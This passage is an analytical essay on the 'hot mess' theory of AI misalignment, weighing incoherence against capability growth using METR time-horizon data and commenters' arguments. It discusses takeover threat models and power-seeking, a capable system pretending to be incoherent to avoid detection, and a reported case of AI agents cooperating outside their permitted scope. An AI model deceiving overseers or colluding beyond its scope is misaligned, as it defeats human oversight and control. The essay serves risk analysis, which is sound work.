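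The results on difficulty give the threshold argument some support. Models' errors are less consistent on tasks that are hard for them, which parallels premise 2 about humans and civilization. A far more capable model would find today's hard questions easy, but people would probably give it harder ones, and its errors might be just as erratic at the limit of its ability. Coherence might then depend on how far a mind's ability exceeds what its current task requires, in which case no general level of ability would guarantee it.

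None of the models in these studies is far above human ability in every area, and consistency in one area may not carry over to another. Larger models also aren't necessarily more capable in general, because developers may train models of different sizes differently.

Training on human text makes the trends in preferences even harder to extrapolate. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more alike, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Larger models may simply be better at reproducing the preferences common in human writing. In that case their consistency would come from people, and their hyperbolic discounting might too. The trend could then stop once the models imitated people's preferences accurately.

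## AI systems that have only just crossed a threshold

Any AI system far above human ability will have weaker predecessors, and the timing argument applies to them too. Suppose a port tests each new AI model on clearing its cargo. The first model that can do the job will probably only just manage it, because if much less ability had been enough, the port would already be using an earlier model. If minds near a minimum are incoherent because they are near it, as premise 2 implies, this model may be about as inconsistent as people are.

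The threshold claim therefore makes human incoherence more relevant to some AI systems. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 can disregard human incoherence when thinking about minds far above the minimum, but not when thinking about the first capable minds, which would be in much the same position as humans.

A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess essay plans for AI systems that have only just crossed a threshold. The commenter expects AI systems to be about as messy as people, at least at first, and denies that most work on AI risk assumes they will be less messy. The commenter would consider it a great achievement if people could use such systems to end the period of acute risk from AI.

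How well the comparison with humans works depends on what kept earlier models from doing the job. *The Problem*, an essay on advanced AI, predicts that weak AI systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. The port's models might have known customs law better than any official for years, but failed only because they lost track of which containers they had inspected. The first model to pass would then be just steady enough for the job. But if earlier models failed because they couldn't read blurred stamps, the first to pass might be perfectly steady, even though it is barely able to do the job.

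### How long a system stays near the threshold

Evolution has had little time since farming began to move humans away from the minimum, but AI developers replace their models within months. In the overshoot bound, the rate *r* at which ability rises is tiny for a species and large for AI, so even a short delay can put the AI system in use well above the minimum.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, timed human experts on a set of tasks and tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

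If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and becomes eight times as long. So if the port needs a year to get permission to use AI, the best model available by then can handle tasks eight times as long as those the first model to pass the trial could handle. By comparison, at the average rate in the fossil record, a year of evolution adds about a third of a cubic millimetre to the human brain.

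*The Problem* points out that AI systems are physically easier to enlarge than brains, because childbirth limits brain size. Developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. This may not make the system ten times as capable, but developers can try it without waiting thousands of generations.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from The Information, a technology news outlet. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

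AI may also speed up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own work, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. Readers can't easily check the estimates, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

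Even so, the period near the threshold might last a couple of years, because no port would rely on a model that fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Suppose clearing a shipload takes a person 40 hours, and a model is equally likely to ruin the job in each of those hours. If the job takes *t* hours and the model's 50% horizon is *h* hours, its chance of success is

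*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The table shows how this chance would rise after the first model reached 50%, with the horizon doubling every four months or every twelve.

| Months after the first model reaches 50% | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 58% |
| 8 | 84% | 65% |
| 12 | 92% | 71% |
| 24 | 99% | 84% |

Real success rates may not follow this formula, but if they roughly do, a few years of slower progress would greatly affect how often people have to rely on barely capable systems. The port could also prolong the problem by giving each better model a harder job.

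### Task length is not coherence

The fast doubling may hold only for certain kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks behind the original trend were in software engineering or research. The longest took people 16 hours, so the tasks couldn't directly test whether a model could do a week's work. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

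Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs because a computer can check whether each one works, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check.

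The measurements seem fairly repeatable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new testing software, most results were within the old margins of error. It is less clear whether the measurements describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Naam argues that they don't. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier and the horizons far shorter. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the right-hand column of the table may be the better guide, and systems will stay near each threshold for longer.

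None of these figures measures coherence, though people sometimes read them that way. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes METR's measure as a test of how long models stay coherent, and finds it absurd to claim that models become less coherent while companies compete to score well on it. The objection has some merit, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

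The same commenter allows that a model could become more capable without becoming more coherent over time. Developers could teach it to solve every familiar kind of problem but not to break a new problem into familiar ones. It would then be better than most people at most tasks but still have a short time horizon. The commenter thinks this matters little in practice because companies want models that can solve new problems.

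Two models with the same time horizon can differ greatly in coherence. Suppose both succeed at half of all 40-hour tasks. One always fails at the same half, for the same reason, while the other fails at a different half each time. The horizon also measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works. A model that finishes a week of human work in 20 minutes has kept to a plan for only 20 minutes, so the result doesn't show whether it would pursue the same goal days later. Measurements of how incoherent models' errors are bear more directly on coherence, but they don't test this either.

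### Amoebas and bleach

How long AI systems stay incoherent matters less if incoherent systems can be just as dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein infers from his survey that a superhuman system is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal steadily, and that people should therefore worry less about AI as an existential threat. Another commenter on his essay replies with a parody written from an amoeba's point of view.

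In one parable, some amoebas fear that a powerful "human being", told to maximize food production, would wipe them out with bleach and soap. One amoeba writes an essay pointing out that this assumes humans pursue their goals consistently. It surveys living things, finds that the more intelligent ones are less coherent, and concludes that amoebas have little to fear. But people kill amoebas all the time, mostly as a side effect of cleaning the kitchen, and they don't need consistent goals to do it.

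The commenter adds that a group's worst outcomes can get worse even as its behaviour becomes more predictable on average. Suppose an insurer expects to pay £1,000 on each policy, with a standard deviation of £1,000, and claims are independent. With 100 policies, the total payout has a standard deviation of £10,000, or 10% of the expected total. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation falls to 1% of the expected total but rises to £100,000. Similarly, if more and more powerful agents act in ways that partly cancel out, the remaining accidents could still become more destructive.

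The parody refutes the idea that an agent has to be more coherent than its victims to destroy them. Sohl-Dickstein doesn't quite claim that, since he accepts that incoherent AI has risks. A weaker version of his argument still holds, that incoherence makes a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. As the commenter points out, someone would then have to show how much incoherence reduces the danger, and whether it grows fast enough to offset the growth in power.

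The parody is also weakest for systems that have only just crossed a threshold. People can destroy amoebas by accident because people are vastly more powerful. An AI system that can barely do a customs officer's job has no such advantage over customs officers, so its lapses could give them time to stop it. People can also look for the system's weaknesses, which amoebas can't do with people. In Go, players used a much weaker AI program to find glaring weaknesses in the strategy of Leela Zero, a program that many had considered unbeatable by humans. Some people hope that the first superhuman systems will have many such weaknesses, which is reasonable as long as people can find them faster than developers, or the systems themselves, can fix them.

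A system could also be much less coherent than the classic fears assume and still seek power. Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged the US Congress to be among the least coherent organizations. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* imagines a Congress that could achieve almost anything it wanted. It would probably still gather money and resources, since these are useful for nearly every goal its members have. The post favours Lauro Langosco's suggestion that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings than how coherent it is.

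### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein treats a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this formula, a less coherent system could be more dangerous. Suppose one system has a total capability of 1 and applies 80% of it coherently, while its successor has a total capability of 10 and applies 40%. The successor's effective capability is 4, five times the first system's 0.8. Sohl-Dickstein presents this possibility as a way his conclusion could mislead.

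The formula also leaves out how each system uses the rest of its capability. The first system puts 0.2 into actions that serve no steady goal, and its successor puts in 6, 30 times as much. This waste makes the system safer if the actions are harmless, but could make it more dangerous if they include sending payments or opening valves.

The commenter who plans for messy AI does nearly the same multiplication and calls the result general competence. This commenter says the usual arguments about AI risk still work if we replace "intelligence" with "competence". A system too incoherent to take over the world would also do badly in the marketplace, so companies will try to increase competence, whichever factor they start with.

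METR's time horizon is closer to effective capability than to the total capability in the formula, at least for software. It counts only tasks that models finish, so any incoherence that stops them from finishing has already lowered it. Reducing it again for incoherence would count that incoherence twice. The horizon has been rising quickly.

### Accidents and warning signs

Sohl-Dickstein replies to people who fear incoherent AI that its failures would be more like industrial accidents or misinformation than conquest. In the original blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagined an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Sohl-Dickstein also expects such failures to be easier to see coming. A system with a steady wrong goal might cooperate until cooperation no longer served that goal, whereas incoherence "will be obvious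 at every stage of development".

That is plausible for frequent failures but not for rare ones. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 attempts, 100 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, and a million uses would produce about 100 failures. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* questions whether incoherence was obvious at every stage of the development of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. It adds that a clever system with a steady goal could pretend to be incoherent.

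METR's August 2026 report describes AI agents that acted together outside their permitted scope. It partly supports Sohl-Dickstein, since the failure appeared during an evaluation, but the agents cooperated, and accidents don't usually happen that way. Sohl-Dickstein himself later said that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible danger.
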